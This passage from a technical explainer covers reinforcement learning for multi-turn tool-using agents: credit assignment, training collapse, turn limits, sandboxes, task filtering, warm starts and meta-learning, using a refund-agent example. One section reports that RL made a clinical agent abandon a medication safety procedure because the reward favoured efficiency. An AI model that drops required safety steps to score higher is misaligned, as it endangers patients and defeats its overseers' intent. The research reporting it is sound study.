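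A trajectory also contains text that the model did not write, such as the order record that `get_order` returns. The model reads this text, but the update code leaves it out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises). If the loss included it, every successful attempt would teach the model to write order records, and the agent might begin to invent delivery dates instead of looking them up. ToRL, the early experiment with a code interpreter that Wolfe describes, masked the interpreter's output in this way.

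The record must also contain the exact tokens the model chose. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, so if a harness saves only the text, the update may later use tokens that the model never produced. *Rufus-Air* (2026) therefore treats the saved tokens as authoritative. It also rules out training on tool calls that the software repaired after the model wrote them. *Miles v0.1* (2026) points out that mismatches like these corrupt the update without raising an error, so a developer may notice only that the agent is learning badly.

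### One bad step among forty good ones

Suppose a long refund case goes wrong at step 3, when the agent opens the order of another customer with the same surname. It then takes forty sensible steps, which include checking the policy, confirming the amount and filling in the refund correctly. The money still goes to a stranger, so the attempt scores 0. Working out which steps caused the failure is called credit assignment.

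GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If two of the eight attempts succeeded, every token the model wrote in this failed attempt gets −0.58, including those in the forty good steps. Training can still work because the update adds up the whole group. If the agent confirmed the amount in all eight attempts, that habit receives $2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58$, which is zero. If four of the failures opened the wrong order and neither success did, that mistake receives $4 \times (-0.58)$, or about −2.3. This assumes that the model treats similar steps in different attempts alike. It also takes many groups to average out coincidences. If both successes happened to skip the policy check and all six failures included it, the update would discourage checking the policy.

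PPO tries to find the mistake with a second network, the critic, which predicts the rest of the reward from the history so far. The change in its prediction shows how much each step helped or hurt:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 until step 3 and 0.02 from then on. Then $\delta_t$ is −0.23 at step 3 and 0 at most of the forty good steps. In practice PPO combines $\delta_t$ with the later changes, $\hat{A}_t = \sum_k (\gamma\lambda)^k \delta_{t+k}$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage uses nothing later than the critic's next prediction. When $\lambda$ is 1, it is the actual return minus the prediction, which relies less on the critic but also lowers the advantages of steps 1 and 2 because of what happened at step 3.

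An intermediate option is to split the attempt into segments, such as finding the order and handling the refund, and give every step in a segment the change in prediction from the segment's start to its end. The table compares the three options on the failed case. All rows use $\gamma = 1$ and skip division by the standard deviation, and the per-turn row uses $\lambda = 0$.

| Advantage computed per | Steps 1–2, harmless lookups | Step 3, wrong order | Steps 4–43, good steps |
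|---|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt | −0.25 each | −0.25 | −0.25 each |
| Segment (1–3 and 4–43) | −0.23 each | −0.23 | −0.02 each |
| Turn | 0 each | −0.23 | −0.02 for the last, 0 for the rest |

Per-turn advantages look clearly best here, but only because the critic's predictions reflected the fact that the order belonged to someone else. Otherwise, the prediction would have stayed at 0.25 until the end, and the final step would have received all the blame. Using segments requires good predictions at fewer points, but some steps within each segment get blame they don't deserve.

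Developers could also measure a step's value directly by restarting the shop from that point and trying several continuations. This quickly takes too much compute, because eight continuations at every turn would produce 32,768 attempts after five turns.

In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) propose return batch normalization (ReBN), which takes less compute because it needs no critic. It computes a return for each turn, the discounted sum of the rewards from then on, and normalises the returns over all turns in the batch. But ReBN distinguishes between turns only if there are rewards before the end or $\gamma$ is below 1. In the failed refund, the only reward is a 0 at the end, so every turn has a return of 0 and the forty good steps are again penalised along with the mistakes. ReBN could help here only if the shop gave partial credit for finding the right order.

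### Which method does better

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO, PPO, plain REINFORCE and REINFORCE with ReBN in eight environments, using Qwen3 base models. GRPO did reasonably well in the three single-turn environments but fell behind in number guessing and Sudoku, where rewards arrive during the game. PPO got the best result in the long Sudoku game but did badly in Minesweeper, probably because its critic was inaccurate. ReBN clearly improved on plain REINFORCE and was the most consistent of the four, although the team proposed it themselves.

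The discount factor, $\gamma$, mattered too. In one game, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. With $\gamma$ below 1, it learned to halve the range each time, which takes about 5.6 guesses. GRPO applied to whole attempts has no discount, so a slow success gets the same reward as a quick one unless the builder changes the reward or limits the number of turns.

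*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares GRPO with REINFORCE++, which adds PPO's clipping and a penalty for moving away from the original model to REINFORCE.

| Model and method | TextCraft (crafting game) | BabyAI (grid world) | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 75.0 | 93.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 70.0 | 13.3 |
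| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 83.0 | 92.2 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE++ | 73.0 | 84.4 | 24.0 |

GRPO performed better in every comparison, and the small model trained with it beat the larger one trained with REINFORCE++. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the environment in Xi and colleagues' formal set-up gives only one reward, at the end, so per-turn returns would have added little information. REINFORCE++ is also a different algorithm from ReBN.

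GRPO seems a sensible start for the refund agent because the shop is easy to reset to the same state eight times and the main reward comes at the end. The case for a critic grows stronger with longer attempts. When an attempt's history grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness may summarise it and continue, which splits the attempt into several training examples. Eight attempts at the same task then yield different numbers of examples, of very different lengths. GLM-5.2's developers, whom Wolfe quotes, switched from GRPO to PPO with a critic for this reason.

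### When training makes an agent worse

All these methods can also fail after a promising start. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on three small puzzles and a 3-billion-parameter model on the shopping site WebShop, with at most five turns per attempt. Both PPO and GRPO worked on WebShop. On two of the puzzles, Sokoban and a choice between two gambles, scores rose and then collapsed with both methods, though later with PPO than with GRPO. The models reasoned in varied ways early in training but ended up repeating a few fixed phrases. The paper calls this the "Echo Trap" because the model trains on its own output, which reinforces whatever wording happened to precede a reward.

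When PPO trained a model on Frozen Lake, a puzzle with slippery ice, the spread of rewards between attempts dropped sharply at step 40, an early warning of collapse. The average reward collapsed only at step 90, when the gradient also spiked, and recovery after such a spike was unlikely. Wang and colleagues could delay or prevent the collapse by training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. Keeping the top 75% of tasks extended the stable period from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less from this filtering. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model and raising the upper clipping limit also helped.

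The models also stopped reasoning at length. In Sokoban, the average reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. The reward depended on solving the puzzle, so a model that solved it by trial and error scored as well as one that planned. Wang and colleagues present the collapse as a problem of multi-turn training, but it also happened in the gambling puzzle, which has only one turn, so long interactions cannot be the whole explanation. The warning signs are worth watching in any training run, but the step numbers will not carry over because the models were tiny by current standards.

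One common warning sign turned out to be unreliable. Many developers track entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, and worry when it falls. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that reasoning can stay varied while it stops depending on the task. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning, then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

The last term, which developers usually monitor, measures how much the reasoning varies for a given input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input, and it can fall to zero without developers noticing. A refund agent in this state might plan to check the order, the policy and the card in every case, wording the plan differently each time, even when the customer only wants to know where her refund is.

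The test for this "template collapse" takes reasoning from, say, 64 tasks and computes which of the 64 prompts makes each piece most probable. If the reasoning ignores the prompt, the correct prompt ranks first only about 1 time in 64. One measure based on this test had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations. A correlation of 0.39 is only moderate, but it is enough to prefer the new measure to entropy.

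Wang and colleagues trace the problem to tasks on which all attempts score about the same. The reward then has almost no effect on the update, while other terms in the objective, which keep the output varied and close to the original model's, have as much effect as ever and act the same way on every task. Leaving such tasks out of the update made the model's reasoning depend more on the input and improved its performance.

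### Lengthening the attempts gradually

Limiting the number of turns is another way to keep training stable. Xi and colleagues trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the agent improved faster at first, but its performance then collapsed. With a fixed limit of five, training was stable but the agent stopped improving early. They then started with a low limit and raised it in stages, so that the agent could learn basic skills on easy tasks before it could explore for more turns. This gave the best final result of the three.

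They then used the method in five environments, without any demonstrations beforehand.

| Environment | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Trained, fixed limit | Trained, rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Search questions | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |

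Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. The rising limit added between 2 and 6.5 points. On WebArena, where the trained models' scores move in steps of 2 points, the gain is probably two tasks. The limit helped consistently across five environments, which is more persuasive than any single difference. Some of the trained agents still clicked, hovered and scrolled long after they had reached the right page. GRPO's lack of a discount may be part of the reason, since the extra clicks did not lower their reward.

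A builder who copies this schedule has to know how many steps the shortest solution takes. The simple kettle case takes about ten steps, so a limit of five would make every attempt fail. The refund agent could start with a limit of about twelve and move on to the fifty-step cases later. The fifty-step cases are much longer than the attempts in either experiment on collapse, so expecting a rising limit to keep training on them stable is an extrapolation.

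### Sandboxes and stragglers

Copying the shop's small database for all 1,024 attempts is easy, but an agent that repairs software needs a sandbox with its own file system and installed programs. *Sandman* (2026), which draws on 122 production training runs, describes how such a sandbox is used. The system creates it from a stored image, and the agent runs commands and edits files there. When the agent stops, the system extracts its changes, applies them in a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests there. The second sandbox requires more machines, but it prevents anything else the agent did in the first one from affecting the score.

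Starting a sandbox can be slow, so *Rufus-Air* prepares each task in advance as a snapshot that resumes in seconds. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes DeepSeek's system, which runs the agent loop separately from the training job on the GPUs and can pause sandboxes when that job is interrupted. Agents also build new environments on this system. Before the system packs an environment for training, it deletes leftover data so that reference answers don't end up in the agent's copy.

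A few slow attempts can hold up all the others. *Libra* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-14B worked on coding tasks, the longest 10% of attempts took up more than half of the total rollout time. These attempts often ran long because tool calls failed and the model went through rounds of diagnosis and retrying. A synchronous system finishes all attempts before it updates the weights, so many GPUs sit idle while the slowest attempts finish.

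Asynchronous training avoids most of this waiting. The learner updates the weights as soon as enough groups are complete, while other attempts continue. *MOLT* (2026) reports that this made its training 2.4 times faster. The drawback is that some of the data is stale. If an attempt began three updates ago, an older policy produced it, and training on it may reinforce choices that the current model would not make. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the policy lag in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

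Developers usually limit the lag and correct for what remains. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model trained this way on coding and search tasks, with limits on how far each token's probability may have moved since the attempt. In *RAGEN*, using each batch for five or ten updates led to slower learning and worse generalisation than collecting fresh attempts for every update. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) reports stable training on mathematics for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four. This does not contradict the *RAGEN* result, because the *FlashREINFORCE* method was built to tolerate stale data and draws fresh attempts for every update.

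*FlashREINFORCE* also drops the groups. GRPO cannot compute any advantage until the slowest of the eight attempts is done. *FlashREINFORCE* makes one attempt per task and uses no critic, so it avoids this wait. With a Python tool and an equal number of attempts, it beat GRPO by an average of 6.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.8 with a 30-billion-parameter one. GRPO stopped using the tool within about 200 steps in the smaller model, so part of the 6.7-point gap reflects one failed run. The researchers ran both methods themselves, and the tasks were mathematics problems with only a few tool calls each.

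Asynchronous training can also favour short attempts, because they finish first. Yang and colleagues had to correct for this when their machine-learning agent drifted towards programs that ran quickly. A refund agent might learn more from simple cases than from the customer with two orders and an expired card.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Papers on these systems often say that rollouts take about 70% of training time, or more. *Let It Flow* (2025) gives "roughly 70%" and cites He et al. and Gao et al., which appear to be *History Rhymes* (2025) and *RollPacker* (2025). *RollPacker* is the more likely source, because the measurements in *History Rhymes* are well above 70%. It timed the phases of training for 14-billion-parameter models that wrote up to 16,000 tokens per response. If the figure does come from *RollPacker*, it describes models that answer a prompt once, and later papers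 have extended it to agents. *SortedRL* (2026) also gives 70% at 16,000 tokens, but as a share of computing resources.

Other measurements vary too much for a single percentage to be useful. *PEARL* (2026) reports a measurement for an actual agent, an 8-billion-parameter model working on SWE-bench.

| Source | Workload | Rollout share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *Libra* | Sequences of 1,000 tokens | 18% |
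| Gholipour and colleagues | Fairly short production-style responses | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | The same with long reasoning | 58% |
| *PEARL* | Software agent | 82% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *Libra* | Sequences of 32,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

The two shares for *Libra* are calculated from its timings and count only rollout and training. As sequences grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, rollout time rose from 30 to 2,850 seconds, while training time rose only from 135 to 527 seconds. Rollout time grew faster because a model has to generate tokens one after another, while the update can process a finished attempt in parallel. Length therefore explains much of the variation in the shares, and agents tend to produce long attempts.

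For agents, 70% is probably too low. In *PEARL*, rollouts took 82% of the time even though they had four times as many GPUs as training did. If the two phases ran one after the other, rollouts used about 95% of the GPU time, not counting idle GPUs. Agents also spend some of their rollout time waiting for tools. *Let It Flow* cites a report that interaction with the environment alone took more than 15% of training time.

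*psRL* (2026) argues that faster rollouts are not enough for agents and instead saves work in the update phase, where many training examples share the same opening text. Gholipour and colleagues suggest judging such methods by the resources needed to reach a given level of performance. Of the 80 methods they compared, only 12 reported both using fewer resources per rollout and needing fewer rollouts.

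## Choosing tasks and demonstrations

Attempts take up most of an agent's training time, so a refund case on which all eight attempts earn the same score wastes a lot of it. Builders therefore look for tasks that the current model solves only some of the time. If the model never succeeds at a task, they can show it demonstrations first.

### Which tasks teach

A task's pass rate, $p$, is the share of the current model's attempts that succeed. If each attempt scores 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$. It peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

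The variance matters because the update learns from differences between attempts. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an update that compares each attempt with the average of the others. With $k$ successes among $N$ attempts, the mean squared advantage is $k(N-k)/(N-1)^2$. For eight attempts, that is 0.33 with four successes and 0.14 with one. GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation. As *SCOPE* (2026) points out, the squared advantages then add up to the same total in every group with mixed results. Under GRPO, it therefore mainly matters whether a group contains both successes and failures.

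| Pass rate | Variance | Chance that 8 attempts are mixed | Chance that 64 attempts are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 15% | 73% |

At a pass rate of 2%, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$, so only 15% of groups contain a success. A group of 64 contains one 73% of the time, but it uses eight times as many attempts, and 64 attempts produce 1.28 successes on average whether they go to one such task or are split across eight. Large groups therefore make most sense when a builder has few tasks.

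Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. This range leans heavily towards hard tasks. Variance in outcomes can't explain that, because it is ten times higher at a 70% pass rate than at 2%.

One possible explanation comes from the mathematics in Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They consider training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. The distance between that model and the best one under the penalty is

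$$D = \ln\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, $D$ is close to $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$. When the penalty is weaker, $D$ can fall below this expression, contrary to Bae and colleagues' claim that it is a lower bound. At $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, $D$ is 4.3 and the expression gives 12.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, $D$ is greatest at a pass rate of about 10%. So a hard task may leave the model with more to learn overall, even though any one group of attempts is less likely to teach it something.

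*SCOPE* extends the variance argument to rubric scores and keeps tasks whose average score is between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a weaker guarantee of variance, because eight attempts that all score 0.5 also average within that range.

### Why the useful tasks keep changing

Suppose the refund agent gets each step right 93% of the time. It then completes 48% of ten-step cases but only 3% of fifty-step cases, so it learns mostly from the short ones. Once training raises its per-step accuracy to 98%, it completes 82% and 36%, and the long cases become better practice. A builder should therefore set aside solvable tasks with a pass rate of zero and try them again later.

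Which tasks are useful also depends on the learner. *TreeFlex* (2026) compares two methods for training agents on the same 500 software tasks. One method produced both successes and failures on 217 tasks and the other on 191, but only 158 tasks were in both sets.

Bae and colleagues measured pass rates during training on mathematics problems, discarded problems outside a chosen range, and sampled replacements until the batch was full. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on five tests by 4.2 points. When they instead filtered once before training, using the starting model's pass rates, the average was 26.3%, the same as without filtering. But filtering once by a larger model's pass rates raised the average to 28.4%, so a fixed selection can still help.

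Another option is to change where attempts start. When Zhu and colleagues trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on software tasks in the usual way, only 26 and 31 of the 64 groups in an average batch, respectively, were mixed. They then started new attempts at lopsided tasks partway through an earlier attempt. If one or two of eight attempts had succeeded, the new attempts began with the opening steps of a success. If six or seven had succeeded, they began with the opening steps of a failure. The update excluded the replayed steps. In the refund shop, a fifty-step case could begin with the right order already open.

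The 14-billion-parameter model matched the usual method's best score of 27.4% in half the time, and its own best score was 29.5%. These figures average repeated tests of one training run, so another run might give different results. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, helping the model with hard tasks alone reduced the training needed from 211 steps to 186, and also making easy tasks harder reduced it to 110. Builders who drop easy tasks may be underestimating their value. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) reviews other methods, which generate new tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

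### Human ratings of difficulty

People's ratings of task difficulty are a poor substitute for agents' pass rates, though they would be much easier to collect. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, only 11.1% of the tasks people rated easy were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for them. Agreement was better for tasks people rated hard, 76.3% of which were hard for agents too. Agents often fail at reading a screen and clicking in the right place, which people do with hardly any noticeable effort.

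Yang and colleagues trained a model on human labels to predict whether fixing each artificial bug in SWE-smith would take under 15 minutes, up to an hour, or longer. According to jxzhangjhu, these ratings predicted whether an agent could solve a task, but not how much training on that task helped.

Predictions based on agents' own results do better. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) predicts difficulty mainly from how scattered the correct fix is and how large the project is. Its predictions have an AUC of 0.863, so they rank a random harder task above a random easier one about 86% of the time. *DARE* (2026) defines difficulty as the share of agents that fail a task, so its estimates depend on which agents have been tested. Such estimates are useful for sorting a large pool of tasks with little compute, but the builder still needs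 the current model's pass rate to know which tasks that model can learn from now.

### Five filters

Most generated tasks never become useful practice. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for agents that work on a Linux command line. A language model receives a random combination of category, complexity and scenario, such as log analysis by an engineer debugging a server, and writes the instruction and a hidden description of the files and the expected result.

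The first filter checks that the task builds. The language model writes a recipe for a container, which is an isolated system with the right files and programs. It also writes tests for the container's starting state. If the container fails these tests, the model receives the errors and tries again, for up to three rounds. It then writes the final tests, which must fail before the agent has done anything.

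To check that a task is solvable, Gandhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 attempt it 16 times and kept the task if at least one attempt passed. This discarded about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. It also removed some tasks that were hard but solvable, because if o3 has a 5% chance of solving a task, all 16 attempts fail 44% of the time. The filter therefore limits the set to roughly what o3 can do. Barber and Denain mention a different check, in which a second person solves the task without seeing the solution.

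The third filter removes trivial tasks. o3 solved roughly half of the 3,255 tasks in all 16 attempts, so those tasks would teach a model as strong as o3 almost nothing. Gandhi and colleagues kept them, which was sensible because they were training much weaker models.

The fourth filter removes copies of test benchmarks, since training on them would make test scores meaningless. According to jxzhangjhu, most builders check for copies only coarsely, by excluding a few software projects or relying on release dates, and few measure whether tasks overlap in meaning. Gandhi and colleagues generated their tasks before the release of their test benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their tasks therefore can't be copied from it, but both sets could still resemble the same older material. In the refund shop, a test case with a chipped teapot and a €35 refund is practically a copy of the kettle case, but an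 exact text comparison would miss it.

The last filter keeps tasks that are informative for the current model, and builders have to repeat it throughout training.

| Filter | Usual check | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | The environment starts and passes its initial tests | 12% to 13% at each of three steps in *Agent World Model* |
| Solvable | A strong model succeeds at least once | About half in *Endless Terminals* |
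| Not trivial | A strong model does not always succeed | Would be about half of the rest in *Endless Terminals*, judged by o3 |
| Not a copy of a test | Excluded projects or release dates | Rarely reported |
| Informative now | The current model both succeeds and fails | 52% to 60% of groups for Zhu and colleagues; 57% to 62% of tasks in *TreeFlex* |

These losses multiply. A project that started with 1,000 candidate tasks and lost 12% at the first filter, half at the second and 55% at the last would have about 200 informative tasks left, even if the other two filters removed none.

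### From generated tasks to a human-made benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues trained three models with PPO. Each task got 16 attempts of up to 16 turns, and the reward was 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. Two of the models had no prior training on terminal demonstrations. The third, based on Qwen3-8B, first received supervised training on 15,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, GLM-4.6.

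| Model | Warm start | Held-out generated tasks, before and after | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B gained more than 40 points on the generated tasks but only 1.2 on Terminal-Bench, or about one more solved task out of 89. The models clearly learned to solve tasks like the generated ones, but very little of this carried over to Terminal-Bench, although Gandhi and colleagues call the improvements there substantial.

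Gandhi and colleagues suggest some reasons. Their tasks resemble programming puzzles more than the vague requests people make, and may cover too little of fields such as machine learning, where the best model solved nothing. Of the tasks this model failed in all five attempts, it got stuck repeating the same commands in 39% and reached the 64-turn limit in 26%. It had trained with only 16 turns. Later sets such as *SETA* (2026), with over 4,500 environments, add control over difficulty and diversity.

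Gandhi and colleagues also conclude that a warm start amplifies the gains from reinforcement learning, and jxzhangjhu repeats this as a finding about transfer. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the warm-started model was built on a different base model from the other two. Before reinforcement learning, it did slightly worse on Terminal-Bench than Qwen2.5-7B. Testing the claim properly would require training the same base model with and without the demonstrations.

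### Demonstrations and the warm start

Some demonstrations come from experts who record themselves doing the task, which is slow and usually leaves out their reasoning. Others come from a stronger model that attempts each task several times. The builder keeps the successes, often only a few per task so that easy tasks don't dominate. jxzhangjhu notes that many commercial models hide their reasoning, which makes their demonstrations less useful for training. In *R2E-Gym*, agents trained on trajectories with written reasoning solved 34.4% of problems, compared with 30.4% for agents trained without it.

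The third source is production records, such as the shop's old conversations. These include the staff's mistakes, so a builder would have to keep only conversations that ended in the right refund and followed the current policy. Barber and Denain report that companies such as Cursor, which makes a code editor, can also turn user data into new training tasks.

A warm start has to get the model to write valid tool calls and succeed at least occasionally. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) compares training with and without a warm start, which *Endless Terminals* does not. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on tool-calling tasks with GRPO alone, its reward soon fell to nearly zero and stayed there. When supervised training came first, the same model's reward rose steadily and came close to the maximum. jxzhangjhu therefore recommends stopping the warm start as soon as the model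 follows the format and solves some tasks.

A longer warm start can leave the model imitating its demonstrations too closely to explore. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained screen-navigating agents with one to five passes over the demonstrations. The agent with one pass began reinforcement learning with a lower reward but learned faster and finished with the highest reward. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning added less after a longer warm start, though this is weaker evidence because a model that starts higher has less left to gain. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how much training on demonstrations can change the model. In mathematics, models trained this way explored more and eventually overtook those with an ordinary warm start.

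Reinforcement learning can also undo what the demonstrations taught. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warm-started an agent to follow a safety procedure for medication refills. Reinforcement learning then raised the overall reward, but the agent's score on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032 with GRPO and to 0.043 with finer credit assignment. The remaining reward favoured efficiency over following the procedure. The refund agent could learn from demonstrations to ask for confirmation, then lose the habit if the verifier doesn't check for it and shorter attempts score higher.

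### How the teacher limits the student

A teacher that never solves a task can't provide a successful demonstration of it, so jxzhangjhu describes the teacher's ability as a ceiling. Even a good teacher can be a bad one to imitate. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate Gemma 4 31B on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench and on the shopping site WebShop. The teacher solved 65.1% and 53.1% of these tasks.

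They compared this with a method in which the teacher reviews the student's own attempts and explains and corrects each wrong action. The student then trains on the explanations and corrections.

| Tasks | Student | Untrained | Imitating the teacher | Trained on critiques and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 50.4% | 46.6% |
| τ²-bench | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
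| τ²-bench | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 53.3% | 60.3% |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 65.3% |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 62.6% |
| WebShop | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 58.9% |

Imitation helped on τ²-bench but made every student worse on WebShop. The students kept searching until they ran out of turns, apparently because they had learned from the teacher to explore but not when to buy.

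The students trained on critiques all beat the teacher on WebShop, so the teacher's success rate did not limit theirs there. But the teacher could see information hidden from the students, such as the correct actions or the grading criteria, and removing this information on τ²-bench lowered the students' scores by 7.5 points on average. Critiques with corrections also beat corrections alone in all eight comparisons. The average gain was 8.4 points, or 5.6 without one gain of 27 points.

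Zeng and colleagues then used Nemotron to test both kinds of warm start on τ²-bench. Reinforcement learning after imitation earned higher rewards on the training tasks than reinforcement learning without a warm start, but did no better on new tasks. Starting from critiques raised the score on new tasks by about 5 points. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the test used one small model, but the imitation result is a good reason to judge a warm start on tasks outside the training set.

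### Learning from 400 tasks without demonstrations

Besides using demonstrations, trainers can get an agent past the stage where nearly every attempt fails by making the environment more helpful at first and then withdrawing the help. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don’t Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*. They used the multi-turn part of the function-calling test BFCLv3, in which the agent handles several requests in a row, training on 400 of its 800 tasks and testing on the other 400.

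Environment Tuning trains the agent in four stages. In stage 1, the agent earns rewards only for correct formatting and valid tool calls. Stage 2 introduces the ordinary tasks, more informative error messages and partial credit. The partial credit is the share of requests after which both the environment's state and the tool results are correct, so an agent that handles three of four requests earns 0.75. Stage 3 adds tasks with missing information, missing tools or very long histories. Stage 4 restores the original error messages, because the agent won't have the more informative ones when it is tested.

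The original error messages could be misleading. When an agent tried to book a flight with a city's name instead of its airport code, the error said only that no route was available. The new message says that the airport code is invalid, which hints that another tool can look it up. The file-deletion tool rejected full paths with an error suggesting that the file didn't exist, and the new message says that the tool accepts only file names. In the refund shop, an error could state that the order arrived 41 days ago and the limit is 30, instead of just "refund failed".

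| Qwen2.5-7B | Average on the 400 test tasks |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.0% |
| GRPO on all tasks from the start | 17.4% |
| After stage 1 | 15.5% |
| After stage 2 | 25.8% |
| After stage 3 | 32.0% |
| After stage 4 | 36.9% |

In a separate run without the stages or better messages, training collapsed after about 70 steps. On tasks with missing information or tools, the better messages added over 20 points, and replacing partial credit with a pass-fail reward left the score near zero. Lu and colleagues also needed a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the original model, whereas both *RAGEN* and Gandhi and colleagues got better results without one. The right penalty evidently depends on the task and the rest of the method.

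The 36.9% is impressive for 400 tasks, but it comes from the same benchmark as the training. Lu and colleagues also appear to have used 100 tasks from the test half to decide when to change stages. xLAM-2-8B, which was trained on synthetic demonstrations, scored 70.5%, so a builder with good demonstrations should probably use them.

Lu and colleagues argue that models trained on demonstrations generalise badly, citing xLAM-2-8B's score of only 5% on a new web-search test. But Llama-3.1-8B, the base model they use for comparison, scored 1%, so xLAM's low score doesn't show that demonstrations made it worse. The better evidence for their method, Environment Tuning, is that it raised Llama's score to 15%. It also raised the web-search score of ToolACE-2, which already had supervised training in tool use, from 9% to 14%, although ToolACE-2's score on a memory test fell from 22.8% to 19.6%.

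## Training a model to learn across attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the model only by updating its weights. Each attempt at the kettle case starts with an empty context (the text the model can read while it works), so the second attempt's context doesn't include what went wrong in the first. The weight updates stop after release, so an agent that meets a shop with an undocumented rule may break that rule in every attempt.

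Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model to improve from one attempt to the next without a weight update. In the inner process, the model makes several attempts at a task and can read what happened in the earlier ones, so its behaviour changes. In the outer process, reinforcement learning updates the weights to favour early behaviour that led to success later. The idea goes back to *RL²* (2016), in which a recurrent network kept what it had learned about the current task in its activations while a slower algorithm trained its weights. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network had to maximise its total reward over several episodes, so it needed to explore each new task quickly.

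### Two refund routes and three attempts

Suppose the refund agent starts work in an unfamiliar shop with two ways to send money. Route A goes through an overloaded payment service and works half the time, at random. Route B always works in 40% of shops and never works in the rest. The agent can learn these odds in training, but it can't tell in advance whether Route B works in this shop. It makes three attempts, and each success earns a reward of 1.

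An agent rewarded for each attempt separately chooses A, because 50% is better than 40%. It chooses A again on the second and third attempts for the same reason, so it never finds out whether B works. An agent rewarded for the whole sequence tries B first. If B works, it uses B for the other two attempts, and otherwise it switches to A.

| Reward covers | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Expected successes |
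|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The whole sequence | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

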